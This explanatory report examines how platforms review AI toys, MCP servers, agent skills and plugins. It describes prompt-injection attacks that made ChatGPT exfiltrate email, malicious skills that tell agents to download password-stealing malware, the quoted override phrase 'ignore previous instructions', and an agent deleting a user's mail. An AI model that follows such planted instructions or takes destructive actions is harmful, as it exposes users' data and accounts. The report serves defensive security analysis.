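NBC News examined Anthropic's sign-up process and found that organisations must agree to extra guidelines on products for minors, but developers who register as individuals never see them. A toymaker could therefore miss the guidelines by choosing the wrong option. As with the read-only label on a tool, whether the safeguard applies depends on the developer's own answer.

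Some toymakers seem to have used Google's models despite the ban. PIRG found five toys on sale that were advertised as running on them, and more than 20 advertised as running on OpenAI's. Some of the advertisements are doubtful. NBC News notes that some toymakers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' systems.

In reply to the report, OpenAI told PIRG that it has strict policies on protecting minors and acts against developers who violate them. "These rules apply to every developer using our API", it wrote. It also said that it runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to help ensure that nobody uses its services to harm minors.

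PIRG's sign-up test could not measure that monitoring, because a chatbot that is 15 minutes old has produced little to monitor. In principle, OpenAI is well placed to spot a toy because it receives the developer's instructions along with the child's words, and the instructions for a talking bear will often mention that the listener is a child. A classifier could search for such instructions and find products whose makers had declared nothing at sign-up. OpenAI has not said whether its classifiers do this.

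### The FoloToy case

Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, had already been a practical test of OpenAI's monitoring. In November 2025, U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Trouble in Toyland* (2025) reported that Kumma performed worst in tests of four toys with AI chatbots. It told the researchers where to find knives and matches, explained how to light a match, and talked at length about sex.

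OpenAI's model powered the bear. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) quotes OpenAI saying it had suspended FoloToy that week "for violating our policies". FoloToy stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reported that the bear was on sale again by mid-December. The National (2025) reported that FoloToy had changed the bear after the audit.

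OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG reported the bear. Presumably OpenAI's classifiers had either missed such conversations or flagged them without anyone acting. The mistake is easier to understand if the classifiers processed only the conversation. PIRG's testers were adults who raised sexual topics on purpose, and the rules may allow a frank answer to an adult, though not one from a teddy bear.

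It is also unclear how much the suspension achieved. When PIRG checked for its March 2026 report, FoloToy was still advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore suggests that FoloToy might have lied, opened another account under a different name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It could also have bought access through another company.

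If FoloToy's advertising was false, the ban worked. If FoloToy had a second account, the ban closed one account without keeping the company out, which is predictable when sign-up requires only an email address and a credit card. If it was running a downloaded model, OpenAI could not have cut it off. OpenAI gave no details that would show which of these was true.

Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports on PIRG's next round of tests, in November 2026, which covered seven toys. The Kumma bear had improved and now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Two other toys failed. The GoLabs AI Panda gave the researchers ten places to look for knives around the house, and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row.

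Alilo had also received bad publicity. In December 2025, Harding reported that OpenAI was investigating the company, and Alilo told NBC News that it was conducting a detailed review. The suspension may be why FoloToy fixed its toy and Alilo did not, but two companies are too few to tell. FoloToy's own audit, the loss of sales or a better model could each explain the difference instead.

Shops have also acted. Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys that PIRG had flagged in November. Retailers can remove a toy without knowing which model it uses or whose account it runs on, but they too acted only after an outsider had tested the toys.

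### Planted submissions in MCP registries and a skill marketplace

OX Security, which sells software security products, submitted a test entry to MCP registries. In April 2026, its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reported that nine of 11 registries had accepted what it called a "malicious trial balloon". The announcement covers the test in one line and is mainly about how MCP software starts programs on a user's own machine.

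OX's announcement does not name the 11 registries or describe how they admit software, which makes the result hard to interpret. Some catalogues of MCP servers are open indexes that list more or less whatever publishers submit, while others, like the Claude directory, promise some review. Accepting a malicious server breaks a registry's promise only if it promised to screen submissions, though users of an open index may still expect better.

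Acceptance proves only that the submission passed whatever checks the registry made before listing it, not that anyone installed the server, that the registry would have left it up for long, or that a host application would have run the server's tools without asking the user. The sample of eleven registries is also small. Even if OX had drawn them at random from a much larger group, nine acceptances would be consistent with a true acceptance rate anywhere from 48% to 98% (95% confidence interval).

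Two registries did not accept the submission, and the reason could be the most useful finding of the test. If an automatic scan rejected it, the other nine could adopt the same scan. If a person happened to notice something odd, or the submission was still waiting in a queue, they would have less to copy. OX advises users to install only from official directories and gives GitHub's MCP registry as an example, so it evidently thinks some registries are safer than others.

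Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that AIR, another security company, built a fake agent skill, put it on a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. AIR says that every scanner it tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe, and that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The skill was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

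Constantin attributes both results to AIR and cites no outside confirmation of either. The scanner result is easier to confirm, because anyone with a copy of the skill could run it through the same scanners, and Cisco or NVIDIA could easily dispute the result if it were wrong. The figure of 26,000 depends on AIR's own records, and it is unclear what AIR counted as reaching an agent, since one person might run a skill several times or on several machines.

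The 26,000 figure also measures how well the advertisement worked. A criminal could buy an advertisement too, so this does not make the test unrealistic. But the figure is little help in estimating how many people would have found the skill by browsing the marketplace, and it does not measure how many other skills there were harmful.

Cheng and colleagues handled the risk to the public more cautiously than AIR. Once an app had passed review, they removed the violation and used Amazon's and Google's usage data to confirm that no real user had encountered it. AIR let its skill run on strangers' machines and collect their email addresses. This let AIR measure the skill's reach, which Cheng and colleagues could not have done, but it intruded on people who had not agreed to take part.

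### From approval rates to real violators

The recent tests were much smaller than the one on voice apps. PIRG tried five sign-up processes, OX submitted to 11 registries, and AIR planted a single skill. The testers also had an interest in the outcome. OX's announcement also describes new features in its own products, and AIR is in the same business. PIRG campaigns on the issue. In an email to supporters, *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?* (2026), WISPIRG used the March report to argue that AI companies should not leave child safety to developers they know nothing about.

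A tester's commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, and nobody involved seems to have disputed that the submissions were accepted. Commercial interest is more likely to bias which tests get published. A security company would have had little to announce if its fake skill had been caught within the hour, so published tests probably lean towards cases where the platform failed.

None of the four tests included compliant submissions for comparison. Google refused 61% of the rule-breaking voice apps, but if it had also refused 50% of compliant ones, its reviewers would barely have distinguished between the two. Researchers would have to submit matched pairs of apps, with and without the violation, to tell whether a review was strict or arbitrary.

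The tests also can't show what share of the approved products break the rules, which is what matters to users. That share depends on how many submissions break the rules as well as on how good the reviewers are. Suppose reviewers approve 39% of the submissions that break a rule and 90% of the rest. If 10 of every 1,000 submissions break a rule, the reviewers will approve about 4 of those and 891 others, so about 0.4% of the listed products will break a rule. If 200 of every 1,000 do, the same reviewers will approve 78 of those and 720 others, and the share will be about 10%.

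Cheng and colleagues partly measured this by testing children's apps that were already in the stores. They tested 755 of the 3,401 on Alexa, choosing apps that had a poor rating or that might collect data because they had a privacy policy. They found 31 (4.1%) that broke a rule. They also tested all 114 in Google's store and found one (0.9%).

These results make the gap between the two companies look smaller than the planted apps did. Even if none of the 2,646 Alexa apps that the researchers left out broke a rule, Amazon's share for the whole category would be 0.9%, the same as Google's. Amazon's share was probably higher, since the researchers would have missed some violations, but one more bad app would have doubled Google's. Most developers of children's apps apparently followed the rules even when Amazon's review would have let them break them. Google also had far fewer children's apps,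 and Cheng and colleagues suggest that its stricter review may be one reason.

### Changes between review and use

All these percentages describe software as it was when reviewed. Neither Amazon nor Google required a new review when a developer changed the code behind a voice app. Cheng and colleagues could therefore protect the public by removing violations after approval, without another review. A dishonest developer could have passed the review with a harmless app and added a violation the next day.

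Researchers from Ruhr-Universität Bochum and North Carolina State University reported the same weakness in February 2021, after studying 90,194 Alexa skills. They showed that a developer could change a skill's code after approval and use it to trick users into giving up sensitive information, according to The Hacker News' *ALERT* (2021). Amazon had by then told Cheng and colleagues about its additional checks, but the new experiments may have begun before those took effect.

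Security researchers call this kind of problem a gap between the time of check and the time of use. The publisher of the invented "clean_up_inbox" could exploit the same gap, since the approval covers an address and the publisher can change what runs there afterward. More thorough testing before approval would not help, because the harmful version may not exist yet.

When software consists of files, as an agent skill does, a platform operator can make sure that users get exactly the files the operator reviewed. At review, the operator computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files even slightly. Before loading the skill, the host application computes the hash again and refuses to continue if the two differ. Every update therefore needs a new review. The check covers only the files, so if the software relies on an outside service, whoever runs that service can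 still change what it returns.

The operator can't hash remote code because it never has the files. It could require publishers to run their code on the operator's machines, which would at least let it see when the code changed. Of the 234 apps that Cheng and colleagues sent to Amazon, 203 ran on a hosting service that Amazon provided for Alexa, so Amazon could presumably have sent those apps back for review whenever their code changed. The usual explanation, that reviewers can't see what runs on someone else's server, therefore applied to only the other 31, which the researchers hosted on Amazon's general cloud service.

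Platform operators can also repeat the review. If an operator retests every tool once a month and a publisher makes a harmful change at a random time, users are exposed for an average of 15 days before the next test, assuming that test catches the change. A publisher who supplied the reviewer's test login can recognize the reviewer's calls and could behave well only for that account, so retests work better when reviewers use ordinary accounts and give no notice.

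A chatbot's behaviour can change when the provider replaces the model, as with custom GPTs, and it can even change within one conversation. PIRG found in 2026 that the safety filters of the two failing toys became less reliable as conversations went on. Green describes an earlier test in which a chat with the Alilo bunny about *Peppa Pig* and *The Lion King* drifted to sexual topics within 20 minutes. A reviewer who stopped after three replies, as Amazon's reviewers often did, would probably have approved the bunny.

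A child may talk to a toy for hours, longer than any entry review will last. But when a toy uses a model through an API, each reply comes from the provider's servers, so the provider can check it before sending it. If the developer's instructions describe a young listener, the provider could block sexual content at any point in the conversation and in any version of the toy. The provider would have to recognise the toy from those instructions, so a developer could avoid the check by not mentioning the child.

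## Harmful listings found in skill marketplaces

The skill that AIR planted was deliberately harmless, but criminals had been publishing harmful skills since at least January 2026. Their first large target was ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. OpenClaw is the agent that deleted Summer Yue's mail. It was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, according to SC Media, and reports from those weeks use all three names. A skill can use any access the user has given the agent, which often includes mail, calendars and private messages.

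### The first wave on ClawHub

OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious open-source software, reports that the first 28 malicious skills appeared from 27 to 29 January and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February. On 1 February, Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, with help from his own OpenClaw agent. Koi (2026) reported that 341 (11.9%) were malicious and that 335 of those seemed to come from a single campaign.

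The campaign's skills posed as ordinary tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and YouTube summarisers. Their documentation looked professional and told the user to first install another program, which stole passwords, browser data and wallets. In most cases, the skill itself contained only an instruction to download the malware from elsewhere. Two skills outside the campaign worked as advertised but also opened a back door during normal use.

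ClawHub placed few restrictions on publishers, an approach Koi describes as permissive, and did not yet scan every skill for malware. It also accepted suspicious names. Twenty-nine skills imitated the name of ClawHub's own command-line tool, and dozens of others had names that differed only in a few random characters at the end. A short script could have held most of these for human review. Removing them one at a time worked poorly. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes an imitation of the official tool that disappeared on 3 February while a variant with a slightly different name stayed up, with nearly 100 installs.

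### What ClawHub changed

Later in February, OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check every skill published on ClawHub, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). OpenClaw explains the procedure:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into one archive and computes its hash.
2. If VirusTotal has already analysed an identical archive, ClawHub uses that result.
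3. Otherwise ClawHub uploads the archive, and a language model reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they do.
4. ClawHub approves the skill if the result is "benign", adds a warning if it is "suspicious", and blocks downloads if it is "malicious".
5. ClawHub scans every active skill again each day.

The scan starts only after publication, so a harmful skill may be available for a short time. Suspicious skills also stay available, with a warning. OpenClaw calls the scan "not a silver bullet" because a harmful request in plain English matches no virus signature, though the language model in step 3 might still detect such a request.

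Users can report a skill by email. Steinberger also added a reporting feature, according to OpenClaw Launchpad's *ClawHub Malicious Skills Report*, a weak source because it is unsigned. OpenClaw's announcement contains no new rule about who may publish. An identity check would have made it harder to publish hundreds of skills from disposable accounts, but it would do less against an attacker who takes over an honest publisher's account. Red Hat (2026) makes this point about plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, arguing that anyone who installs one is trusting the developer's entire release process and that users depend on the maintainer's discipline where the platform has no guardrails.

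### Counts of malicious skills

Other companies soon published their own figures, and some of these changed meaning as they spread. VirusTotal had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills by early February. According to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*, "hundreds" of them had malicious characteristics, a category that ranged from insecure coding to clear malice. TechInformed reported hundreds of "actively malicious" skills, a description that would not cover skills that were only badly written.

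Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills and announced 1,467 "malicious payloads" in the title of its audit. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) gives the number of confirmed malicious payloads as 76. Snyk's number is 37% of the skills scanned, so it probably counts every skill with some security problem.

The largest count comes from the security company ESET, which examined roughly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and classed about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). Paubox reports how much these figures grew between March and May.

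| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | 76 confirmed | 1.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| ESET, March | 60,000 | About 600 | About 1% |
| ESET, May | Nearly 900,000 | More than 3,000 | About 0.3% |

Paubox correctly leads with a fivefold rise in malicious skills, but the number of skills examined rose fifteenfold, so the malicious share fell by about two-thirds. The malicious share also fell in Koi's data. About 6% of the roughly 7,800 skills that ClawHub added in the first half of February were malicious, half the earlier rate.

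ESET and Koi examined different collections, so the fall in the malicious share doesn't prove that skills became safer. A campaign with 335 near-copies can also raise the share in a small marketplace without reaching many people. The early shares also differ between researchers. Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. None of these counts gives the share of installs that were malicious, which would be more useful to users.

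### A family of skills with 1.7 million installs

In July 2026 an attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a look-alike name. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what followed on skills.sh, a skill directory run by Vercel.

The copies were clean when they first appeared there on 5 July. On 11 July the attacker added a harmful instruction to a setup document that came with the skills. An agent would open this document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, and would then download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords and access keys. By 2 August the directory's install counters for the family totalled more than 1.7 million. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and the code within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

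As in the tests with voice apps, the violation came after the skills were listed, and the clean copies had time to collect installs and a high ranking.

The same attacker also put two packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Defenders spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks after the change. An Amazon security service and an outside researcher reported the packages, so PyPI benefited from people who already watch it closely. The packages were probably also easier to recognise because they contained the malicious program itself, whereas the skills contained a sentence telling an agent where to get it.

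An automatic audit could have detected that sentence. In March, skills.sh's *Security Audit* (2026) had rated another skill "critical" because it downloaded a script from an unknown site and ran it. But an audit of the Paperclip copies done before 11 July would have found nothing, and a later one might not have reached the setup document.

The total of 1.7 million installs overstates the number of victims because it adds up several skills that people seem to have installed together. On 11 July, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and six skills together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. By the end of the month, individual skills showed about 300,000 installs, so the family may have been installed about 300,000 times.

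Even that number overstates how many victims there were. As with AIR's figure, one person may be counted several times, and automated systems may reinstall a skill every time they build software. An attacker can also inflate the counter. People who installed the skills before 11 July received clean files, at least at first. Those who received the harmful version would have run the malware only if their agent opened the setup document and followed it. Zenity says it does not know how many unique victims there were.

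The harm may also reach people whom the counter leaves out. Copies of the instructions may survive in other repositories after the takedown, and if the program stole a company's cloud keys, the company's customers could lose data without having installed anything.

In an August press release, Zenity (2026) reported "dozens" of malicious skills in public registries, including one that went undetected for several months and was installed more than 250,000 times. Zenity does not state how many skills it examined, so the release can't show how common malicious skills are. Zenity sells security for AI agents and used the release to launch a scanning service.

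### How a scanner handles prose and code

Traditional malware scanners look for harmful code, but the harmful part of a skill may be a written instruction, and whether it is harmful can depend on the skill's purpose. For example, "Read the file of access keys" is reasonable in a skill that replaces old keys but alarming in one that reports the weather.

NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, an open-source scanner, works in two stages. The first searches every file for patterns such as hidden text, instructions for an agent to ignore its safety rules, and code that runs whatever it downloads. It also traces where data can go, for instance whether the contents of a password file could be sent to an outside server. In the optional second stage, a language model compares the skill's stated purpose with what its code does, and discards findings that make sense in context.

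NVIDIA reports that the second stage raises precision to about 87% but doesn't report recall, so the figure doesn't show how many harmful skills the scanner misses. It also lists what the scanner can miss, including text in images, encrypted code, instructions in languages other than English, and behavior that occurs only when the skill runs. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* describes a version that looks for 68 patterns.

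NVIDIA's scanner scores a skill by adding 50 points for each "critical" finding, 25 for each "high" one and fewer for milder ones. It multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts, and recommends against installing the skill only if the score is above 50. A skill whose only finding is "high", such as code that reads passwords, therefore scores at most 32.5 and gets the advice "caution". NVIDIA's newer guidance is stricter and tells publishers to block a release over any critical or high finding until someone fixes or formally accepts it.

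*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how this worked at Workloft, a small company that runs a fleet of AI agents. Alfred and Bob scanned 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, including everything the agents load and some skills they had not installed. They used only the first stage.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Critical or high findings | 276 |
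| Findings that were malicious | 0 |
| Findings that were accurate but not malicious | 7 |
| False alarms | 269 |
| Harmless items the scanner would have blocked | 41 of 107 |
| Planted malicious skills the scanner blocked | 9 of 10 |

The count of 276 excludes another 5,174 alarms that one rule raised about ready-made code inside two plugins. Prose triggered many of the false alarms. Some skills quoted the phrase "ignore previous instructions" to warn the agent against it, and the scanner flagged the quotation. The scanner also flagged the company's own security software, which contained the patterns it was built to block.

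The one planted skill that got through sent private settings to an outside server from a JavaScript file, and SkillSpector does not trace data in JavaScript. Another contained a plain-English request for the data, which the scanner caught only because the request named a particular type of file. The company used its own blocking rule, and under SkillSpector's default threshold of 50 points, four of the ten planted skills would have passed.

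This test comes from one company and used only ten planted skills, with attacks the testers wrote themselves. Detecting nine of the ten is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The false alarm results are based on more cases, but all of them come from one company's files.

The results still help to show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Suppose a marketplace used this rule and it blocked 90% of malicious skills and 38% of harmless ones. On ClawHub as Koi found it on 1 February, the rule would have blocked about 307 malicious skills and 964 harmless ones, so roughly one blocked skill in four would have been malicious. In ESET's collection, where one skill in 300 was malicious, it would have blocked 2,700 malicious skills and about 344,000 harmless ones. Reviewing the blocked skills at five minutes each would take one person 14 years of full-time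 work. A marketplace that size has to loosen the rule and miss more attacks, or have a language model do most of the sorting.

A comparison by ramimac.me ran eight scanners without a language model. Each scanner listed the five most suspicious skills, and none of the 40 entries was malicious. In 31 cases, the scanner had correctly described something risky with an innocent purpose. Five of the eight scanners detected one skill that was known to be malicious.

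*Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats from agent skills, describes a scanner category that flags any skill with direct access to money, and notes that such access is not inherently malicious. If every warning is counted as an attack, the total will include legitimate budgeting tools.

Zenity's service runs the skill instead of reading it. An agent uses the skill in a sealed-off environment stocked with fake passwords, and the service records which files the agent opens and which addresses it contacts. This can expose an instruction that the skill fetches only at run time. But the test has to trigger the harmful step, which in the Paperclip copies meant asking the agent to install or start the program. An attacker's server could also send harmless content to a machine that looks like a test environment.

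Users may also misread scanner results that are shown side by side. The audit on ClawHub's *memory-keeper* page reports that 63 of 63 security vendors found the plugin clean, while the entry for SkillSpector reads "could not complete". The 63 vendors mostly look for known malware, so their results don't show whether the plugin's instructions are safe.

### How Anthropic, Cursor and DeepSeek divide the work

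Anthropic scans some of the skills and plugins that organisations bring into Claude. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, the service is available only on Enterprise plans, where it has been on by default since 2 October 2026 unless the organisation had already chosen a setting. Claude reviews each third-party upload or edit and returns "pass", "warn" or "fail". People can still use a skill that gets a warning, but they see a notice. A skill that fails is blocked, although an owner or an authorised colleague can sometimes allow that version anyway.

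Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* says that a skill stays blocked until its scan is complete, whereas ClawHub's users might be able to use a skill before its scan finishes. However, Anthropic's scan has several exclusions.

| Skill or plugin | Scanned? |
|---|---|
| Third-party upload or edit on an Enterprise plan with scanning on | Yes |
| Anything in the organisation before scanning was on | No |
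| Skill that a user creates with Claude | No |
| Skill uploaded through the API | No |
| MCP server | No |
| Upload in an organisation with its own encryption keys, zero data retention or a setup for US health-privacy law | No |
| Upload on a Team plan | No |

The organisations with special data settings probably hold some of the most sensitive information. Anthropic doesn't explain why it leaves them out of the scan, but scanning requires a temporary copy of the skill, which may conflict with what those customers were promised. For uploads through the API, Anthropic tells organisations to use its review checklist and to pin the version they run. The checklist includes reading every file, running the scripts in a sandbox and looking for outside connections.

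Novaknown criticises the exclusion of Team plans from the scan. Team plans are for 2 to 150 people, while Enterprise has a minimum of 20 seats, so a company of ten would have to pay for twice its staff to get the scan. The criticism is reasonable, because a company of ten is also less likely to employ anyone who can check a script for hidden dangers. Team plans usually start on a setting called "Open", which lets any member publish a skill to the whole organisation without review. An owner can require approval instead, but according to Novaknown, administrators on a Team plan can't see the files in skills that employees create. Novaknown also points out that Microsoft scans every extension in the Visual Studio Code marketplace for free.

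Cursor's *Marketplace security* states that the company manually reviews every plugin before listing it and every update before releasing it. All plugins must be open source, so outsiders can check them too. Reviewing updates blocks the method the Paperclip attacker used, at least for the plugin's own files. Cursor can do this because it works with a small group of partners it trusts. It plans to admit more publishers later, which will make the reviews harder to keep up. Cursor still tells users that they install plugins at their own risk.

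Harness, DeepSeek's open-source agent, had about 35,000 third-party plugins and 1.54 million daily users in early November, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026). About 60% of active users had made or installed at least one plugin. DeepSeek plans an official marketplace and better plugin security, but has not announced what it will check. Meanwhile, an experimental feature lets users add third-party plugin lists, whose maintainers decide what to include, according to 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026).

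Until the marketplace opens, much of the protection is up to the user. DeepSeek recommends running Harness in a virtual machine or container with limited privileges, and reviewing the code the agent writes. A container would limit what a malicious plugin could reach, but many of the 1.54 million users probably don't know how to set one up. Harness's own settings may not have been a good substitute. In September, 雷峰网's *DeepSeek Harness 的插件体验短板* reported that the strictest security level had no real effect and that an installed plugin could read the user's API key.

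## Security disclosures in which responsibility was disputed

People generally agree that a marketplace should remove a skill that steals passwords, but they agree less about who should act when an outsider can misuse legitimate software. When a security researcher reports such a problem to the platform operator, the operator may answer that the developer or the user should have prevented it. Three such disputes, over ChatGPT plugins in 2023 and over MCP and Claude Desktop in early 2026, publicly documented where OpenAI and Anthropic thought their duties ended.

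In each disclosure, attackers could use prompt injection, which means placing instructions in a web page, email or calendar entry for a model to read and carry out.

### ChatGPT plugins that acted without asking

In May 2023, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, showed that a web page could use ChatGPT to steal a user's email. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, the programmer Willison called it the first working attack he had seen that took private data through ChatGPT plugins.

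The attack used two plugins, neither of them malicious. WebPilot fetched web pages, and Zapier's plugin could read the user's mail because the user had given it access. When the user asked ChatGPT to open Rehberger's page, ChatGPT followed the instructions it found there. It fetched the latest email through Zapier, summarised it, and passed the summary to an outside server through WebPilot. Security researchers call a program in ChatGPT's position a confused deputy, because an outsider tricks it into misusing its legitimate authority.

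*ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post by Rehberger on Embrace The Red, reports that Zapier promptly added a confirmation step that required the user to be signed in. An ordinary link in the chat would not have been enough, because the attacker's text could have told ChatGPT to open it. Rehberger wrote that plugin developers had little or no guidance on which threats they had to handle and which ChatGPT handled. He asked for a "security contract" that would set out each party's duties.

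OpenAI already required plugins to ask before altering a user's data, but that rule would not have stopped the email theft, which altered nothing. Zapier's plugin only read a message, and WebPilot only fetched a page.

OpenAI then added a broader criterion to reject any plugin that did not enforce confirmation before taking an action. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger checked whether OpenAI was applying it. He found 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth and so probably acted on a user's behalf. He sampled a few of the 51 and found more that an attacker could misuse. A malicious web page could use one of them, Chat with Code, to make all of a user's private GitHub repositories public. Rehberger had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times and received little response.

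OpenAI removed the Chat with Code plugin only after other people noticed the problem. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* describes a Reddit post by someone whose ChatGPT had unexpectedly created an entry on GitHub, apparently by accident. The topic reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and a few hours later OpenAI took the plugin down for not asking users to confirm. OpenAI could therefore enforce its confirmation requirement quickly when it chose to, but other vulnerable plugins stayed in the store. A reviewer could have seen the same violation before OpenAI listed Chat with Code by asking the plugin to change something.

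Iqbal and colleagues also reported their findings on plugins to OpenAI that year. OpenAI decided that the issues did not pose a security risk "to the platform". The researchers answered that the issues also put users and plugins at risk. OpenAI could be right about the platform itself, because a stolen email harms the user but leaves ChatGPT working normally. One plugin vendor told the researchers that it had already reported a problem to OpenAI that only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

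When the fault was in OpenAI's own code, OpenAI fixed it. TechTarget reports that the security company Salt Labs found a weakness in how ChatGPT signed users in to plugins. A sign-in normally includes a random value, which lets the software check that the person finishing the process is the one who started it, but OpenAI had used a value that an attacker could guess. Salt Labs still wanted OpenAI to give developers clearer instructions on sign-in, because developers could make similar mistakes in their own services.

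Rehberger had urged OpenAI to build protection into ChatGPT so that not every developer had to worry about it. A publisher that adds its own confirmation step may lose users to a less careful rival. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, a question on OpenAI's developer forum, Saif complained that Zapier's approval page made the product worse to use and asked whether others had found a middle ground. A prompt in ChatGPT would slow every plugin equally, so no publisher would be at a disadvantage.

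OpenAI first moved plugins into custom GPTs as Actions, which kept a similar structure. It later added confirmation prompts to ChatGPT itself, so publishers no longer have to write their own, though the labels they give their tools still influence when the prompts appear.

### MCP kits that run whatever command they receive

The dispute over MCP concerns servers that run on the same machine as the host application. The host has to start such a server before using it, and MCP's official software kits include code for this. The method is called stdio, short for standard input and output, the channels the two programs then use to exchange messages.

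1. The host application reads a command from its settings. The command names a program and gives it some instructions, much as a person would at a command line.
2. The kit passes the command to the operating system, which runs it.
3. The kit tries to open an MCP session with the program.
4. If the program does not answer as an MCP server should, the kit reports an error, but by then the program has already run.

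This is harmless when the developer wrote the command. But a stranger who can change the settings can run any program on that machine with the host application's privileges. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* dates OX Security's first contact with Anthropic about this to 7 January 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* dates the published report to 15 April.

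OX found four ways for an outsider to change the command.

| How the outsider got in | Products affected |
|---|---|
| A settings page accepted any command | LangFlow, LiteLLM and others |
| A filter on commands let harmful ones through | Flowise, Upsonic |
| A coding assistant edited its own settings after reading a malicious page | Windsurf |
| A website hid the option of a local server, but the software behind it still accepted one | DocsGPT, Letta AI |

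OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes how the company ran commands on six live services. The company also found 915 copies of LangFlow, a tool for building AI agents, that anyone on the internet could reach. LangFlow gave every visitor a session token without a login, and the token was enough to change the settings. LangFlow's makers designed it for use on a local machine, so whoever put the copies online shares the blame.

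The number of CVEs, or publicly numbered vulnerabilities, changed over time. OX Security's announcement listed ten products but gave two of them the same CVE number. A later copy of its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 12 products, each with its own number, and five related vulnerabilities that other researchers had reported separately. It also lists Letta AI and LangFlow, without CVE numbers.

Fixes came more slowly. The Hacker News (2026) marked LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched in April, and Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* also lists Flowise as patched. Upsonic's developers added a warning. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that more than ten serious vulnerabilities were patched, but that seems to be the number OX had disclosed. In May, an OX researcher said in Muncaster's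 *AI Autopsy* (2026) that Windsurf's security team had never responded.

OX's larger figures describe possible exposure. Using a search engine for internet-connected machines, it found 7,374 publicly reachable servers, and it estimated that "up to" 200,000 instances were vulnerable. Its figure of 150 million downloads is an even weaker guide to the number of victims. According to flyingpenguin, MCP's Python kit accounts for 73 million, LiteLLM for 57 million and another framework, FastMCP, for 22 million. Installing either framework can also download the kit, so one installation may count twice. Automated systems can also inflate the total, as they can with skills. Patch Day Alert knew of no confirmed attacks by criminals when it wrote.

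### What Anthropic said and what OX said about it

OX Security wrote in its announcement that Anthropic declined to change the protocol because the behaviour was "expected". According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic also told OX that running commands was an explicit part of how these servers work and that the design was "a secure default". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes Anthropic as telling OX that the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability, because the user must explicitly permit "the file change".

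The statement about a file change seems to concern coding assistants, which ask for permission before they edit their own settings. It does not apply to LangFlow, where a stranger could send a new command to someone else's machine without the owner being asked to approve it.

OX accused Anthropic of "Fault-Diversion", meaning that it pushed the work of checking commands onto developers. None of the quoted statements mentions developers' duties, but ITPro reports that Anthropic's updated security policy emphasised developers' responsibility for securing their code. OX's accusation therefore seems right in substance, though the motive it implies is OX's own interpretation.

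The same policy now advises developers to use stdio adapters "with caution". Patch Day Alert dates that edit to about a week after OX's private report. The new wording may lead some developers to look more closely, but the kits ran commands as before.

Others gave similar answers. LangChain, whose adapter passes commands to Anthropic's kit, told OX that application authors must check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP's maintainers pointed to the MCP specification. Some developers replied that the commands ran inside a sandbox, and OX accepts that this can protect other users' data. But an attacker could still use the sandbox's computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

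### The case for leaving the kits alone

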